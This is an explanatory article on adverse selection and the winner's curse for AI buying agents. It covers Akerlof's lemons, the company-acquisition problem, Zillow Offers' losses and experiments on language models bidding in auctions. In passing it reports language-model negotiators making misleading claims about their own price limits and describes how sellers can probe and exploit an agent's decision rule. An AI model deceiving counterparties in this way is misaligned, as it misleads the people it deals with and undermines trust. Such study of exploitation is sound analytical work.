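# Adverse selection against AI purchasing and trading agents

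## Why an accepted offer can be bad news for the buyer

Adverse selection occurs when one side of a trade knows more than the other and chooses which deals happen, leaving the less-informed side with worse deals than the average on offer. For example, the people most eager to buy health insurance tend to be those who expect to need it. Insurers used the term before economists built a theory on it. The same problem now affects agents, which are computer programs that choose, bid, negotiate or pay on behalf of a person or firm, called the principal. Agents price houses, bid for advertising space, quote prices in financial markets and, more recently, shop.

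An agent usually starts by estimating what a thing is worth. Even if its estimates are right on average, it can lose money on average, because it buys only from owners who are willing to sell at its price, and the things they sell can be worth less than average.

When a seller accepts a price p, the buyer's expected gain is E[value | the seller accepts p] − p, where the first term is the average worth to the buyer of only those items whose owners would accept p. Using E[value], the average over everything that might be for sale, gives the same result when the seller's answer is unrelated to value. But an owner who knows the item will refuse a middling price for a good one and accept it for a poor one, so a "yes" should lower the buyer's estimate. Most people already have some sense of this. The Program on Negotiation's *Try to Avoid the Winner's Curse When Negotiating* gives the example of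 a shopper who gets a rug for far less than expected and walks away uneasy, sensing that it is not so good after all.

### Acquiring a Company

Samuelson and Bazerman (1984), in *The winner's curse in bilateral negotiations*, turned the point into a problem that researchers have used ever since. Company A wants to buy Company T, whose value depends on an oil exploration project. A share of T is worth v to its present owners, where v is equally likely to be any amount from $0 to $100. Under A's management, it would be worth 1.5v. A must make its offer before anyone knows the result of the drilling. T's owners reply after they learn the result, and they accept any offer of at least v. The task is to decide how much A should offer per share.

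If A offers 60, the owners accept only when v is at most 60. Every value in that range is equally likely, so when they accept, v averages 30 and the company is worth 45 to A on average. A therefore loses an average of 15 by paying 60. The usual reasoning is based on the average of v over all its possible values, which is 50. At that value the company is worth 75 to A, so an offer of 60 seems to leave both sides with a profit, including a gain of 15 for A.

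As with 60, any positive offer p up to 100 loses money on average when the owners accept it. The companies A gets have an average v of p/2 and are worth an average of 3p/4 to A, so A loses a quarter of the price. A higher offer brings in better companies, but A also pays the higher price for the bad ones. Above 100, the owners always accept, and A pays more than 100 for something worth 75 on average. The best offer is therefore zero, even though the company is worth more to A than to its owners in every case except v = 0.

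Hardly anyone finds this answer. *The Winner's Curse* (Thaler, 1988) reports that over 90% of Samuelson and Bazerman's subjects made a positive offer and that a majority offered between $50 and $75, whether or not real money was at stake. Practice did little to help. In a later experiment, 69 business students played 20 rounds for money and learned the company's value and their own profit or loss after each one. Five worked out that they should offer a dollar or less. The rest showed no sign of learning, and the average offer crept up over the last few rounds.

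Charness and Levin (2009), in *The Origin of the Winner's Curse*, found that people overbid even when there is no seller to misjudge. Their subjects chose a bid and then picked one of 100 face-down cards. If the bid was at least the number on the card, they paid the bid and received one and a half times the number. The overbidding largely went away only when Charness and Levin reduced the problem to two possible values and presented the choices as simple lotteries, at which point about 80% chose correctly. They think people struggle to reason from an event that has not happened yet, in this case the bid succeeding.

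Ignoring selection can also make offers too low. *Cursed Rationalizability* (Cohen and Li, 2026) revisits 1994 experiments in which Holt and Sherman varied the range of v. If v runs from X to X + R, the buyer gains (3X − p)/4 on average from an accepted offer of p, and the offer with the highest expected profit is 2X in all of Holt and Sherman's versions. When v is between 1.50 and 6.00, the best offer is 3.00, but buyers who ignore selection offer 3.56. When v is between 0.50 and 1.00, the best offer is 1.00, which every owner accepts, but these buyers offer only 0.81 because they overlook that a higher offer would also attract better companies. The subjects erred in both directions, by even more than this naive calculation predicts. Buyers therefore can't safely correct the mistake just by bidding less, and have to work out which owners would accept at each price.

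### How a used-car market unravels

The company problem has one buyer and one seller. Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, had already analyzed a whole market in which buyers know that sellers have better information. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2001), explaining that year's prize in economics, called the article probably the most important contribution to its field.

In Akerlof's model, the quality x of a used car is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2. A car is worth x to its owner and 1.5x to a buyer. Only the owner can tell a good car from a bad one (a "lemon"), so all cars sell at the same price. If that price starts at 1.50, the average car's value to a buyer, owners whose cars are better than 1.50 keep them. The remaining cars average 0.75 in quality and are worth about 1.13 to a buyer. Once the price drops to that level, the owners of the best remaining cars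 withdraw too, the average falls to about 0.56, and buyers will pay only about 0.84. The price falls by a quarter each round.

Akerlof's proof uses the same arithmetic as the company problem. At any price p, the cars for sale have an average quality of p/2, which is worth 3p/4 to a buyer. Because that is less than the price, buyers don't want to buy at any price, and no car is sold even though a buyer would value each one more than its owner does.

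The market collapses because the owners know more than the buyers. If the owners knew as little as the buyers, they would value a car at 1 and the buyers would value it at 1.50, and any price in between would suit both. The seller can also be the uninformed party. In Akerlof's example of medical insurance for people over 65, the healthier applicants drop out as the premium rises, and the insurer may find no premium that covers the cost of those who remain.

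A less-informed buyer can therefore lose money by continuing to pay for average quality, or withdraw to avoid this and miss trades that would have benefited both sides. Akerlof pointed to institutions that ease the problem. A guarantee moves the risk to the seller, a brand name lets disappointed customers avoid that brand next time, and a license certifies a minimum level of skill.

### The winner's curse

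A buyer that has to outbid rivals can get into similar trouble even when the seller is no better informed. A bidder tends to win when it has overestimated the item's value, and the winner's curse is the loss it makes by not allowing for this. Three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield, Capen, Clapp and Campbell, introduced the term in a 1971 article on bidding for offshore drilling leases. A tract holds the same oil whoever drills it, but each firm makes its own estimate, and the firm with the highest estimate tends to win. Capen told the AAPG Explorer, a petroleum geologists' magazine, that in the early 1960s the company won virtually everything it bid on at one Gulf of Mexico sale and then found that it had overspent. It later bid about 30% of what it thought a lease was worth. *On Competitive Bidding*, a later mathematical treatment, confirmed that a firm's estimates can be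 right on average for all the tracts it bids on and still be too high for the ones it wins. According to Bazerman and Samuelson's *I Won the Auction But Don't Want the Prize*, the effect grows with the number of bidders and with uncertainty about the value. Studies disagree on how badly the oil companies did. Thaler cites one study of 1,223 Gulf leases that found an average loss of $192,128 per lease, and another, with different assumptions about prices and interest, that found profits, although 12 of the 18 firms it examined would have earned more by bidding lower.

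### Knowing the good and knowing the agent

The owners of Company T have an advantage because they know the good they are selling. A counterparty may instead know something about the agent. For example, an agent might value houses from their floor area and postcode but ignore traffic noise, which anyone standing in the street can hear. The owners of noisy houses will find the agent's offers generous and accept them, while the owners of quiet houses can do better elsewhere. The conditional-value rule applies as before, so the houses the agent gets are noisier, and worth less, than the average house with the same floor area and postcode. A dealer who works out the formula can even buy up noisy houses to sell to the agent.

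A seller who knows that a buying agent's reservation price, the most it will pay, is $100 can hold out for $99. This affects the price of a deal more than which deals happen, so it is not adverse selection in the strict sense, but the agent's principal still pays more. Knowing the other side's limit doesn't always help, however. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026), language models haggled over groceries after one side was given the other's limit. With all five models tested, the informed side made misleading claims about its own limit and still got the smaller share of the gains.

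If a seller knows more about the good than the agent does, the agent can pay for an inspection or insist on a guarantee. These remedies may not be enough against someone who has studied the agent's decision rule, so the agent may also need to conceal the rule, vary it or fix its blind spots. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues expect the incentive to exploit agents' decision rules to grow as agents handle more trade. They compare this exploitation to the tricks people use to push web pages up search rankings.

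### Losses with other causes

An agent can do badly in a deal for reasons that have little to do with selection. One is moral hazard, which is harm from a hidden action after the deal. *Agents Require Metacognitive and Strategic Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and van der Schaar, 2025) separates moral hazard from adverse selection in a model of a client who hires an AI agent. The client cannot see how capable the agent is, which makes adverse selection possible, or how much effort it puts in, which creates moral hazard. For example, an AI worker that charges by the amount of text it produces has a reason to pad its answers, even if the client hired it at random.

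Fraud requires a false statement, but the owner of a lemon in Akerlof's market can do just as much damage by staying silent. A penalty for lying doesn't stop such a seller. In the simulated marketplace of *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026), by contrast, a seller can commit fraud by advertising high quality and delivering low quality, and the buyer finds out only after paying. Fraud and adverse selection make each other worse, and Akerlof counted the honest trade that dishonest sellers drive away as part of the cost of dishonesty.

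A buyer whose agent bargains poorly also loses money, even when both sides know exactly what the item is worth. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude models bought and sold goods on behalf of the company's employees. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals*, the 69 participants had $100 each, and the stronger models negotiated better prices, while the people with weaker agents did not notice that they were losing out.

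A rough way to identify a loss from adverse selection is to ask whether it would disappear if the agent could see the item's true value before agreeing. Losses from weak bargaining or from a supplier's slack effort could continue even then.

### What changes when a program makes the offer

Someone who offers 60 for a single Company T can expect to lose 9, because the owner has a 60% chance of accepting and an accepted offer loses 15 on average. If a program makes the same offer to the owners of 1,000 such companies, about 600 accept and the program loses about 9,000, while its naive forecast shows a profit of 9,000. In practice, the owners who ask for a quote would not be a random sample. If asking takes even a little effort, owners with nothing to gain won't ask, and those with nearly worthless companies have the most reason to ask first.

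A standing offer also exposes the rule behind it. Suppose a buying agent's limit is a whole number of dollars from 1 to 100, and it answers yes or no to non-binding asking prices. A seller can find the exact limit in at most seven questions by asking at the midpoint of the remaining range each time. A human buyer might grow suspicious before the seventh, but a program with no memory of earlier questions would not. If the same program acts for thousands of principals, a weakness that one seller finds will work against all of them. Probing is even easier when the seller also has an agent because, as Shahidi and colleagues point out, agents can persist through repeated failures with little effort and carry on many negotiations at once.

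Easy repetition can also help buyers. *Parallelism or Concession?* (2026), a study of purchasing agents, finds that a buyer negotiating with many sellers at once can concede less to each, until the burden of extra conversations and commitments outweighs the gain. It also warns that parallel agents can amplify deception and accidental commitments, and recommends enforcing price caps outside the language model.

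The bigger opportunity is probably in search and expert knowledge. Shahidi and colleagues list used cars and insurance among the markets where an agent could check many sources against one another and catch discrepancies that would take a person hours to find. They also mention home buying, which a family might do once a decade against professionals who do it daily. An agent could draw on millions of transactions. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) suggests that in expert services, where the seller may charge for more than it provides, agents might set prices and form expectations well enough to reduce the risk of the market unraveling.

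The company problem illustrates how much better information could help a buyer. Suppose an agent reads enough drilling reports to narrow the range of v from 0–100 to 50–70. It can then offer 70, which the owners always accept, for a company worth 90 on average to its principal. Even the worst company in that range is worth 75 to the principal, so the purchase is profitable even though the owners still know v exactly and the agent does not.

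## Zillow Offers and the algorithmic buying of homes

Zillow is an American company whose website lists homes for sale and publishes an automatic valuation, called the Zestimate, for homes across the country. In 2018 it also started buying homes through a service called Zillow Offers, following other "instant buyers", or iBuyers, such as Opendoor and Offerpad. An iBuyer uses software to make offers to owners who have much more information about their homes than the software has, so it is an obvious target for adverse selection. Zillow closed the service in November 2021 after overpaying for thousands of homes. Adverse selection probably added to its losses, but the evidence points more strongly to Zillow's decision to bid above the software's valuations shortly before price growth slowed.

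### From valuation to resale

Homeowners could request an offer on Zillow's website. Parker and Putzier (2021) report in The Wall Street Journal article *What Went Wrong With Zillow?* that an algorithm predicted what the home would be worth in a few months, and that Zillow then made a cash offer that allowed for repairs and a profit of at most 2%. Zillow kept the profit low so that owners would not feel cheated, and expected to earn mainly from fees and services such as title insurance. The offer was preliminary, and according to The Seattle Times, iBuyers' bids became final only after an inspection, because it still took a person to spot problems such as a cracked foundation.

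Mind Matters (2021) puts Zillow's average fee at about 7.5% of the price, compared with 5% to 6% for an ordinary estate agent. In return, the seller avoided showings and repairs and could choose the closing date. Zillow then paid local contractors for small jobs such as painting and new carpet, and put the home back on the market.

Zillow Offers depended on its valuations. Bloomberg Businessweek gives the Zestimate's median error as 2% for homes already listed for sale and 6.9% for other homes. On a $300,000 home, those errors come to $6,000 and $20,700, both large compared with a 2% profit. Besides using the Zestimate, Zillow Offers' software judged photographs for features such as natural light and the quality of the finishes, and more than 100 analysts checked the results against comparable sales. At first, local estate agents priced each home as well. Zillow later cut back the human checks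 to make offers faster.

### How errors turn into losses

Suppose a program's valuations are right on average, but the error on any one home is equally likely to be anything from $30,000 too low to $30,000 too high. Owners know what their homes would sell for on the open market, and each would give up $10,000 for a quick sale. The program offers its valuation minus a fee, and resale costs nothing.

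With no fee, owners accept unless the program has undervalued their home by more than $10,000. Two thirds of owners accept, and the program's errors on their homes range from $10,000 too low to $30,000 too high, so it overpays by $10,000 on average.

If the program charges a fee f, owners accept when the error is at least f − $10,000. The average error on the homes it buys is then halfway between that figure and $30,000, which is f/2 + $10,000. The profit per home is the fee minus this average, or f/2 − $10,000. The program therefore breaks even at a fee of $20,000, at which only a third of owners accept.

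| Fee | Owners who accept | Average overvaluation of homes bought | Profit per home |
|---|---|---|---|
| −$10,000 (a bonus) | 5 in 6 | $5,000 | −$15,000 |
| $0 | 2 in 3 | $10,000 | −$10,000 |
| $10,000 | 1 in 2 | $15,000 | −$5,000 |
| $20,000 | 1 in 3 | $20,000 | $0 |
| $30,000 | 1 in 6 | $25,000 | $5,000 |

Raising the fee by a dollar adds only 50 cents to the profit on each home, because it drives away the owners whose homes the program had overvalued least. Better valuations help much more. If the largest error were $15,000, a fee of $5,000 would break even, and two thirds of owners would accept it. The business also depends on how much owners would give up for a quick sale. If that were only $5,000, and errors still reached $30,000, the break-even fee would rise to $25,000 and only one owner in six would accept it.

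### Evidence from five housing markets

*Why is Intermediating Houses so Difficult?* (Buchak, Matvos and colleagues, 2020) provides the most detailed evidence on how real iBuyers cope with this problem. It uses property records and listings from 2013 to 2018 for Phoenix, Las Vegas, Dallas, Orlando and Gwinnett County, near Atlanta. The records include thousands of purchases and sales by Opendoor, Offerpad, Knock, Zillow and Redfin. By 2018, iBuyers had about 6% of the Phoenix market.

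In these years, iBuyers sold homes for about 5% more than they paid, before fees and costs. They paid 3.6% less than other buyers did for similar homes in the same zip code and quarter, a discount of about $9,000 on the average home, and they sold for 1.6% more than other sellers did. If most of the homes had had hidden faults, they should have resold at a discount too, especially since iBuyers renovated little. iBuyers seem to have kept adverse selection under control.

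iBuyers did so partly by being choosy about homes. Buchak and colleagues built a simple pricing formula from recorded features, such as a home's size and age, and from local price trends. It explained over 80% of the variation in prices when an iBuyer was involved and 68% in other sales. Other buyers were apparently responding to features that are hard to put in a formula, such as the view or a neighbor's neglected house. Part of the gap, though, may arise because iBuyers deal in more uniform homes.

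To find out which homes such a formula prices badly, the study applied it to sales from 2006 to 2012, before iBuyers existed, and then looked at which homes iBuyers later bought. iBuyers bought none of the 25% of homes that were hardest to price, and they earned their lowest returns on the harder-to-price homes they did buy. These low returns are the study's most direct sign of adverse selection. If owners accepted offers regardless of the formula's errors, overpayments and bargains would tend to cancel out, however large the errors were.

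iBuyers also avoided homes that were likely to sell slowly, even though the owners of those homes would have gained most from an instant sale. An empty home costs money every month, and a leak can go unnoticed. The expected cost forces the iBuyer to offer less, and the lower offer puts off the owners of good homes first.

### Speed against information

A more thorough inspection would reduce the errors but take longer. To measure this trade-off, Buchak and colleagues built a model of a housing market in which some homes need repairs that only the owner knows about. Ordinary buyers discover the problem through a full inspection, while the iBuyer relies on a quick, slightly unreliable signal and closes the deal in 15 days. Half of the model's sellers are in a hurry. When the model's parameters are set to match the 2018 data, iBuyers account for about 5% of sales.

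The iBuyer needs to be both quick and accurate. If it took 90 days to close, about as long as an ordinary sale, its share of sales would fall to roughly zero, and a delay of only ten days would leave it with less than 1%. If it stayed fast but could not tell sound homes from faulty ones, it would keep just over 1%. The model suggests that even perfect technology would not take its share beyond 20%. Letting someone live in the home while it is for sale would nearly triple the share, to about 14%.

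The model also implies that iBuyers should struggle when the housing market is very hot. If homes typically sell in 30 days without an iBuyer, its speed is worth little to sellers, so few owners of sound homes will accept a discount for it. In a simulation of such a market, about 80% of the homes that the iBuyer bought after a good signal needed repairs. By June 2021, the typical home found a buyer in under 30 days in about 67% of American metropolitan areas, up from 5% a year earlier.

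### The end of Zillow Offers

Parker and Putzier report that Zillow's profits on home sales in the first quarter of 2021 were more than double what the company had expected, because its algorithm had underestimated how fast prices were rising. Zillow's offers were therefore low, and it was falling behind both its purchase target and Opendoor. Managers responded with a plan to buy more homes, called Project Ketchup.

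Shareholders later alleged that, under the plan, purchasing managers added up to 7% to the algorithm's price and purchases more than doubled in a single quarter, according to the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Jaeger v Zillow Order Granting Class Certification Motion* (2024). Parker and Putzier describe the same add-on and report that the system routinely raised the prices analysts had suggested. Zillow bought more than 3,800 homes in the second quarter and 9,680 in the third. Michigan Public (2021) reports that it sold only 3,032 in the third.

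In mid-October 2021, Zillow stopped making new offers for the rest of the year and blamed a shortage of labor and supplies. On November 2, it announced that it was closing the service. In its third-quarter results, Zillow (2021) wrote down the value of its homes by about $304 million because it had paid more for them than it now expected to get back. It forecast a further $240 million to $265 million of losses in the fourth quarter and said it would cut about 25% of its staff, or some 2,000 people. According to Fortune (2021), Zillow owned 9,800 homes at the time, had contracts to buy another 8,200, and expected to lose 5% to 7% on them. The expected losses came to about $30,000 a home. The home-buying business lost $881 million in total in 2021 (Full Stack Economics, *How Zillow's homebuying scheme lost $881 million*).

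Shareholders sued, saying Zillow's leaders had misled them about how well the business was doing. Stempel (2026) reports in *Zillow to pay $212.5 million to settle class action* that the company agreed to the settlement in October 2026 without admitting wrongdoing, subject to a judge's approval.

### How much was adverse selection?

The widely repeated claim that Zillow was buying 74% of the homes whose owners asked for an offer comes from a then-current employee in southern California, cited by Business Insider on November 9, 2021 (Inman, 2021). The employee said executives had wanted 50% to 60%. But Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, told shareholders that only 10% of the people who asked for an offer and eventually sold their home had sold it to Zillow. The two figures can't both describe everyone who asked. The employee may have been describing one region, a few busy months or only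 the owners who got as far as a final offer.

Even if a 74% acceptance rate is right for some group of owners, it is better evidence of overbidding than of worse selection. In the worked example, the program would have to add about $14,400 to every offer to raise acceptance from 50% to 74%. The higher offers would increase its average loss from $5,000 to about $12,200. But the average overvaluation of the homes it buys would fall from $15,000 to about $7,800, because owners of more fairly valued homes would also accept.

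Zillow's add-on was up to 7% of a home's price, about the same as the 5% to 7% that Zillow expected to lose, so it could account for most of the loss on any home that received the full amount. How much of the overall loss it explains depends on how many homes received that amount.

Barton instead blamed the difficulty of forecasting house prices. Zillow's results are good evidence for this explanation too. The company made an average profit of almost 6% on the homes it sold in the second quarter, and by the fall it expected a loss of about the same size. Adverse selection makes a buyer's results worse than its forecasts, so it cannot explain why Zillow did so much better than expected in the spring. Misjudging the direction of the whole market can explain both surprises.

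Still, Zillow's competitors faced the same market and reacted differently. Bloomberg Businessweek reports that Redfin began making more conservative offers in March, and Buchak and colleagues note that other iBuyers seem to have bought fewer homes late in the year. Opendoor and Offerpad both reported record revenue for the third quarter, although both lost money. A falling market hurt Zillow's competitors too. Redfin announced in November 2022 that it was closing its home-buying unit, and Opendoor reported a net loss of about $1.4 billion for that year.

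A shortage of repair crews made things worse but was probably not the main cause. The typical time from purchase to sale rose from about 50 days for homes sold in March to 84 days for those sold in October. An employee told Business Insider that holding a home cost $225 a day in capital, taxes, insurance and other fees. At that rate, the 34 extra days would have cost about $7,650 a home, a serious expense for a company aiming at a 2% profit but only about a quarter of the write-down. The delays also forced Zillow to sell many of its homes in winter, when demand is usually weaker. Project Ketchup had helped cause the backlog by bringing in so many homes and, according to the shareholders, by cutting contractors' pay.

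Comparing the homes Zillow bought with similar homes whose owners refused its offer would isolate adverse selection. A fall in the market would reduce the value of both groups, but with adverse selection, the refused homes would sell for more relative to Zillow's valuations than the homes it bought. In 2019, while promoting the service, Zillow published results for the refused homes only. Inman (2019) reported that 3,200 homes whose owners had refused Zillow's offer later sold for an average of 0.22% more than the offer, or $660 on a $300,000 home. In the worked example with no fee, the refused homes would sell for $20,000 more. The difference suggests either that Zillow's early offers were much more accurate than those in the example or that many owners refused for reasons other than price. The 2019 result is weak evidence about 2021, when Zillow was bidding differently.

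Buchak and colleagues argue that conditions in 2021 were ripe for adverse selection because homes were selling fast and prices were hard to predict, but they decline to speculate on why Zillow expanded anyway. Their estimates suggest a limit to how much of Zillow's losses selection can explain. Hidden repairs in their model cost only about $1,490 per home, far less than the $30,000 per home that Zillow wrote off. But that estimate reflects the easily priced homes that iBuyers were buying in 2018, and Zillow had since become less selective. Seru, one of the study's authors, told Kiger for *Flip Flop* (2021) that Zillow had moved beyond "cookie-cutter" homes and was also bidding more than its algorithm recommended for standard ones.

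Purchase prices in Phoenix fit either account. The real-estate strategist Mike DelPrete found that the median price Zillow paid there rose from $351,000 in May to $475,000 in September, about $65,000 above the city's median. Zillow may have been paying more for the same kind of home, buying more expensive and unusual homes, or both.

Some critics also point to the service's earlier losses, which Wolf Street (2021) puts at $312 million in 2019 and $320 million in 2020, well before the market turned. The business had never been profitable, but a company that is still adding staff and offices can lose money even if it prices every home correctly.

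### When owners can see the valuation

Zillow also publishes its valuations, which may help owners select against it. Anyone can look up a home's Zestimate before deciding whether to ask for an offer. An owner who sees a high figure and knows that the roof leaks has a good reason to ask. The offer might differ from the Zestimate, but the Zestimate still gives owners some indication of whether Zillow's software overrates their home.

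Algorithmic buying can also change the prices the algorithms learn from. Buchak and colleagues found that prices rose in zip codes where iBuyers gained market share, even among repeat sales that did not involve an iBuyer. They attribute the rise to the value of being able to sell more easily. A valuation program trained on recent sales would pick up the higher prices and could raise its next offers. If an iBuyer is overpaying, some of its own overpriced purchases will be among the comparable sales it uses to value the next home.

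### Remedies and their costs

The simplest defense is to buy only standard homes in neighborhoods where recorded features explain most of the price. Seru told Kiger that the remaining errors should roughly cancel out over many such homes. But these homes are usually easy to sell anyway, so the iBuyer gives the least help to owners whose homes are hard to sell.

Inspections reveal some faults that a formula misses. Because the first offer is conditional, the iBuyer can lower it or withdraw if the inspector finds a problem. This leaves the cost with the seller, much as a guarantee does in Akerlof's used-car market. Buchak and colleagues think this is one reason the hidden repair costs in their model were so low. But an inspector who visits once may not notice that the street is noisy at night, and a longer investigation would use up the time the seller is paying to save.

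A fee covers part of the loss from overvalued homes, but it also deters owners whose homes the software values correctly. In 2021 Zillow sometimes charged almost no fee. Parker and Putzier describe a Florida couple whose local agents suggested listing their home for $440,000. Zillow paid just over $450,000 and charged a fee of 0.1%, or about $450. By November it was asking $467,500 after three price cuts, and it had months of holding costs to recover.

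iBuyers can also bid less. Full Stack Economics points out that Zillow's departure left the remaining companies with less competition, so they could make lower offers and keep a bigger margin for error. As with a fee, though, only part of the reduction ends up as profit.

Other companies have tried to avoid owning the homes. Bloomberg Businessweek describes startups that lend customers the money to make a cash offer on their next home, which exposes the lender to the housing market for only a few weeks. Opendoor has moved partly in this direction. Zacks reports that it now relies more on estate agents and lets sellers choose between a cash offer and an ordinary listing. Opendoor's managers say that twice as many sellers reach a final cash offer through an agent as through its older direct channel. An agent who has walked through a home can tell Opendoor about the smell, the layout or the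 neighbors before the company commits to a price.

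## Language models bidding for an item of uncertain value

Owners who sold to Zillow had information about their homes that its software lacked. The winner's curse, familiar from the oil leases, can hurt a bidder even when the seller is no better informed. It arises when an item has a common value, which is the same for every bidder but can only be estimated. A pallet of returned electronics comes close to this if every bidder plans to resell it. An item has a private value when its worth differs between bidders and each bidder knows what it is worth to them, as with a poster that someone wants for a bedroom wall.

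Researchers have tested language models with both private and common values. In the main study, the only reasoning model tested, which works through a problem before answering, bid almost perfectly when values were private but seemed to make large errors when they were common.

### How big the curse is

Suppose a pallet will resell for $100, and each bidder's estimate is equally likely to be anywhere from $80 to $120. The estimates are right on average, but with three bidders the highest one averages $110, because three random points divide a range into four equal parts on average. With seven bidders, it averages $115. If all bidders bid their estimates in a first-price auction, where the winner pays its own bid, the winner loses an average of $10 with three bidders and $15 with seven. In general, with n bidders whose errors are spread evenly between −ε and ε, the highest estimate is too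 high by ε(n − 1)/(n + 1) on average.

A bidder doesn't know whether its estimate is the highest, but its bid only matters if it wins. It should therefore bid as though its estimate is the highest, and subtract $10 with three bidders or $15 with seven. Economists call this bid shading. This reduction alone only lets the bidder break even on average. Kagel and Levin (2001), in *Common Value Auctions and the Winner's Curse*, calculate the extra reduction in equilibrium, where no bidder can gain by changing its own bidding rule. With n bidders, it is about 2ε/(n + 1), which shrinks as competition leaves less room for profit. The two reductions add up to ε, or $20 here. A bidder that subtracts $20 can never lose money, because its estimate is never more than $20 too high.

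In a second-price auction, the winner pays the second-highest bid, so a smaller reduction is enough. Milgrom and Weber (1982), in *A Theory of Auctions and Competitive Bidding*, showed that each bidder should bid what the item would be worth on average if the bidder's strongest rival had the same estimate. In the pallet example, this means subtracting ε(n − 2)/n from the bidder's estimate.

| Bidders | Average error of the highest estimate | Extra reduction for profit (first-price) | Total reduction (first-price) | Total reduction (second-price) |
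|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $10 | $10 | $20 | $6.67 |
| 4 | $12 | $8 | $20 | $10.00 |
| 7 | $15 | $5 | $20 | $14.29 |

These formulas only work if the item's possible values cover a much wider range than the errors. If everyone already knew that the pallet was worth between $95 and $105, nobody should bid more than $105, even with an estimate of $120.

### How people bid

Kagel (2003), a later version of the survey with the same title, describes Bazerman and Samuelson's classroom auctions, in which MBA students bid on jars of coins or paper clips. Each jar was worth $8. The students' estimates averaged $5.13, but the winning bids averaged $10.01.

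Kagel and Levin (1986), in *The Winner's Curse and Public Information in Common Value Auctions*, gave bidders more chance to learn. They drew each item's value at random from a known range and gave each bidder a private estimate within a known distance of it. Bidders started with some cash, kept their profits and had to stop if they went bankrupt. After each auction, they saw all the bids, the estimates behind them and the true value. All the bidders had taken part in at least one earlier experiment of this kind.

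In groups of three or four, the winner made an average of $4.32, compared with $7.48 under equilibrium bidding. In groups of six or seven, the same people lost an average of $0.54, compared with a gain of $4.82 under equilibrium bidding. They bid more aggressively against more rivals, although they had no theoretical reason to. Kagel suggests that they had learned what worked in small groups without understanding why it worked.

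Beginners do worse. Across 11 sessions that Kagel reports, they lost an average of $2.57 per auction over the first nine auctions, and about 41% went bankrupt. Kagel, Levin and colleagues (1989), in *First-Price Common Value Auctions*, found that profits turned positive with experience, partly because the worst bidders went bankrupt. In a later experiment, even very experienced bidders in groups of seven earned only $0.76 per auction, about a fifth of the equilibrium profit. Experience outside the laboratory may not help. Cohen and Li note that construction managers, who bid for contracts for a living, did no better than students.

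The economists Hansen and Lott suggested that overbidding was a sensible gamble because bankruptcy capped the bidders' losses. But capped losses should encourage high bids most in small groups, where people bid best. Kagel also cites simulations in which a cash balance of $4.50 was enough to make overbidding unprofitable, and 48 of the 50 bidders always had at least that much.

### What a cursed bidder overlooks

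The wallet game, devised by the economist Paul Klemperer, isolates the mistake. *Cursed yet Satisfied Agents* (Chen, Eden and Wang, 2021) describes a version in which Alice and Bob each have a wallet containing between $0 and $100, with every amount equally likely. Each knows only how much is in their own. An auctioneer takes both wallets and sells them together in a second-price auction.

Alice has $30. Bob's wallet contains $50 on average, so she bids $80 for the contents of both wallets. If Bob reasons the same way, he also bids $50 more than he has, and Alice wins only when he has less than $30. In those cases he has $15 on average, so the two wallets contain $45, but Alice pays Bob's bid of $65 and loses $20. In equilibrium, both would bid twice what they have. Alice would bid $60, and when she won, she would pay an average of $30 for the same $45.

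Eyster and Rabin (2005), in *Cursed Equilibrium*, built a general theory of this mistake. Their bidders correctly predict how often rivals will make each bid, but underestimate how much those bids depend on what the rivals know. A number χ, from 0 to 1, measures the strength of the mistake. In the wallet game, someone with x dollars bids (1 − χ)·2x + χ(x + 50). As χ goes from 0 to 1, the bid rises from $60 to $80 for someone with $30, and falls from $160 to $130 for someone with $80, because that bidder fails to see that a close contest would mean Bob's wallet is full too.

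Cursed bidders can therefore still make money on average. In the symmetric second-price auctions that Eyster and Rabin analyze, the average winner loses money only if there are at least four bidders. With one exception, any χ between 0 and 0.6 fitted the experiments they examined better than full rationality did. The theory also predicts that the mistake has no effect when values are private, because a rival's information then doesn't affect what the item is worth to the bidder.

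Cohen and Li question the assumption that cursed bidders predict their rivals' bids correctly. Anyone with enough experience to do that should also have noticed their own losses. Their theory keeps the bidders' faulty inference but lets them mispredict their rivals' bids. This seems more realistic for a language model that bids once and has never seen its rivals bid.

### Five language models

*LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2024, revised September 2026) reports the main test of language models. The researchers tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash, the small model Llama-3-8B and the reasoning model GPT-5-mini. In each auction, three copies of the same model bid against one another.

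In the common-value auctions, the item was equally likely to be worth anything from $20 to $29, and each bidder saw an estimate that could be up to $20 too high or too low. The prompt explained this and instructed the bidder to maximize its expected profit and write a short plan before bidding. Each bidder took part in a single auction and received no feedback.

The table shows how far bids were from the theoretical ones on average, as a percentage of a typical theoretical bid. The common-value and private-value columns use different scales, so their errors are not directly comparable.

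| Bidder | First-price, common | Second-price, common | First-price, private | Second-price, private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 47.6% | 18.2% | 24.8% | 5.6% |
| GPT-4o | 60.0% | 40.6% | 27.6% | 8.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 54.1% | 27.2% | 24.1% | 9.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 59.5% | 30.9% | 27.1% | 3.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 30.2% | 14.8% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 53.7% | 32.3% | 38.2% | 54.9% |

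With private values, GPT-5-mini bid almost exactly at equilibrium, even in the first-price auction, where the right bid against two rivals is two thirds of one's value. Its errors with common values are therefore unlikely to come from a general inability to work out an equilibrium. Eyster and Rabin's theory would predict these errors for a bidder that reasons well about everything except what it can infer from its rivals' bids.

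Shah and colleagues also varied the number of bidders from four to seven, using GPT-4o, and recorded the winner's profit.

| Bidders | Average profit, first-price | Winners who profited | Average profit, second-price | Winners who profited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −$2.54 | 24% | $1.30 | 58% |
| 5 | −$4.40 | 6% | $0.07 | 46% |
| 6 | −$5.46 | 4% | −$2.82 | 18% |
| 7 | −$5.55 | 0% | −$2.83 | 12% |

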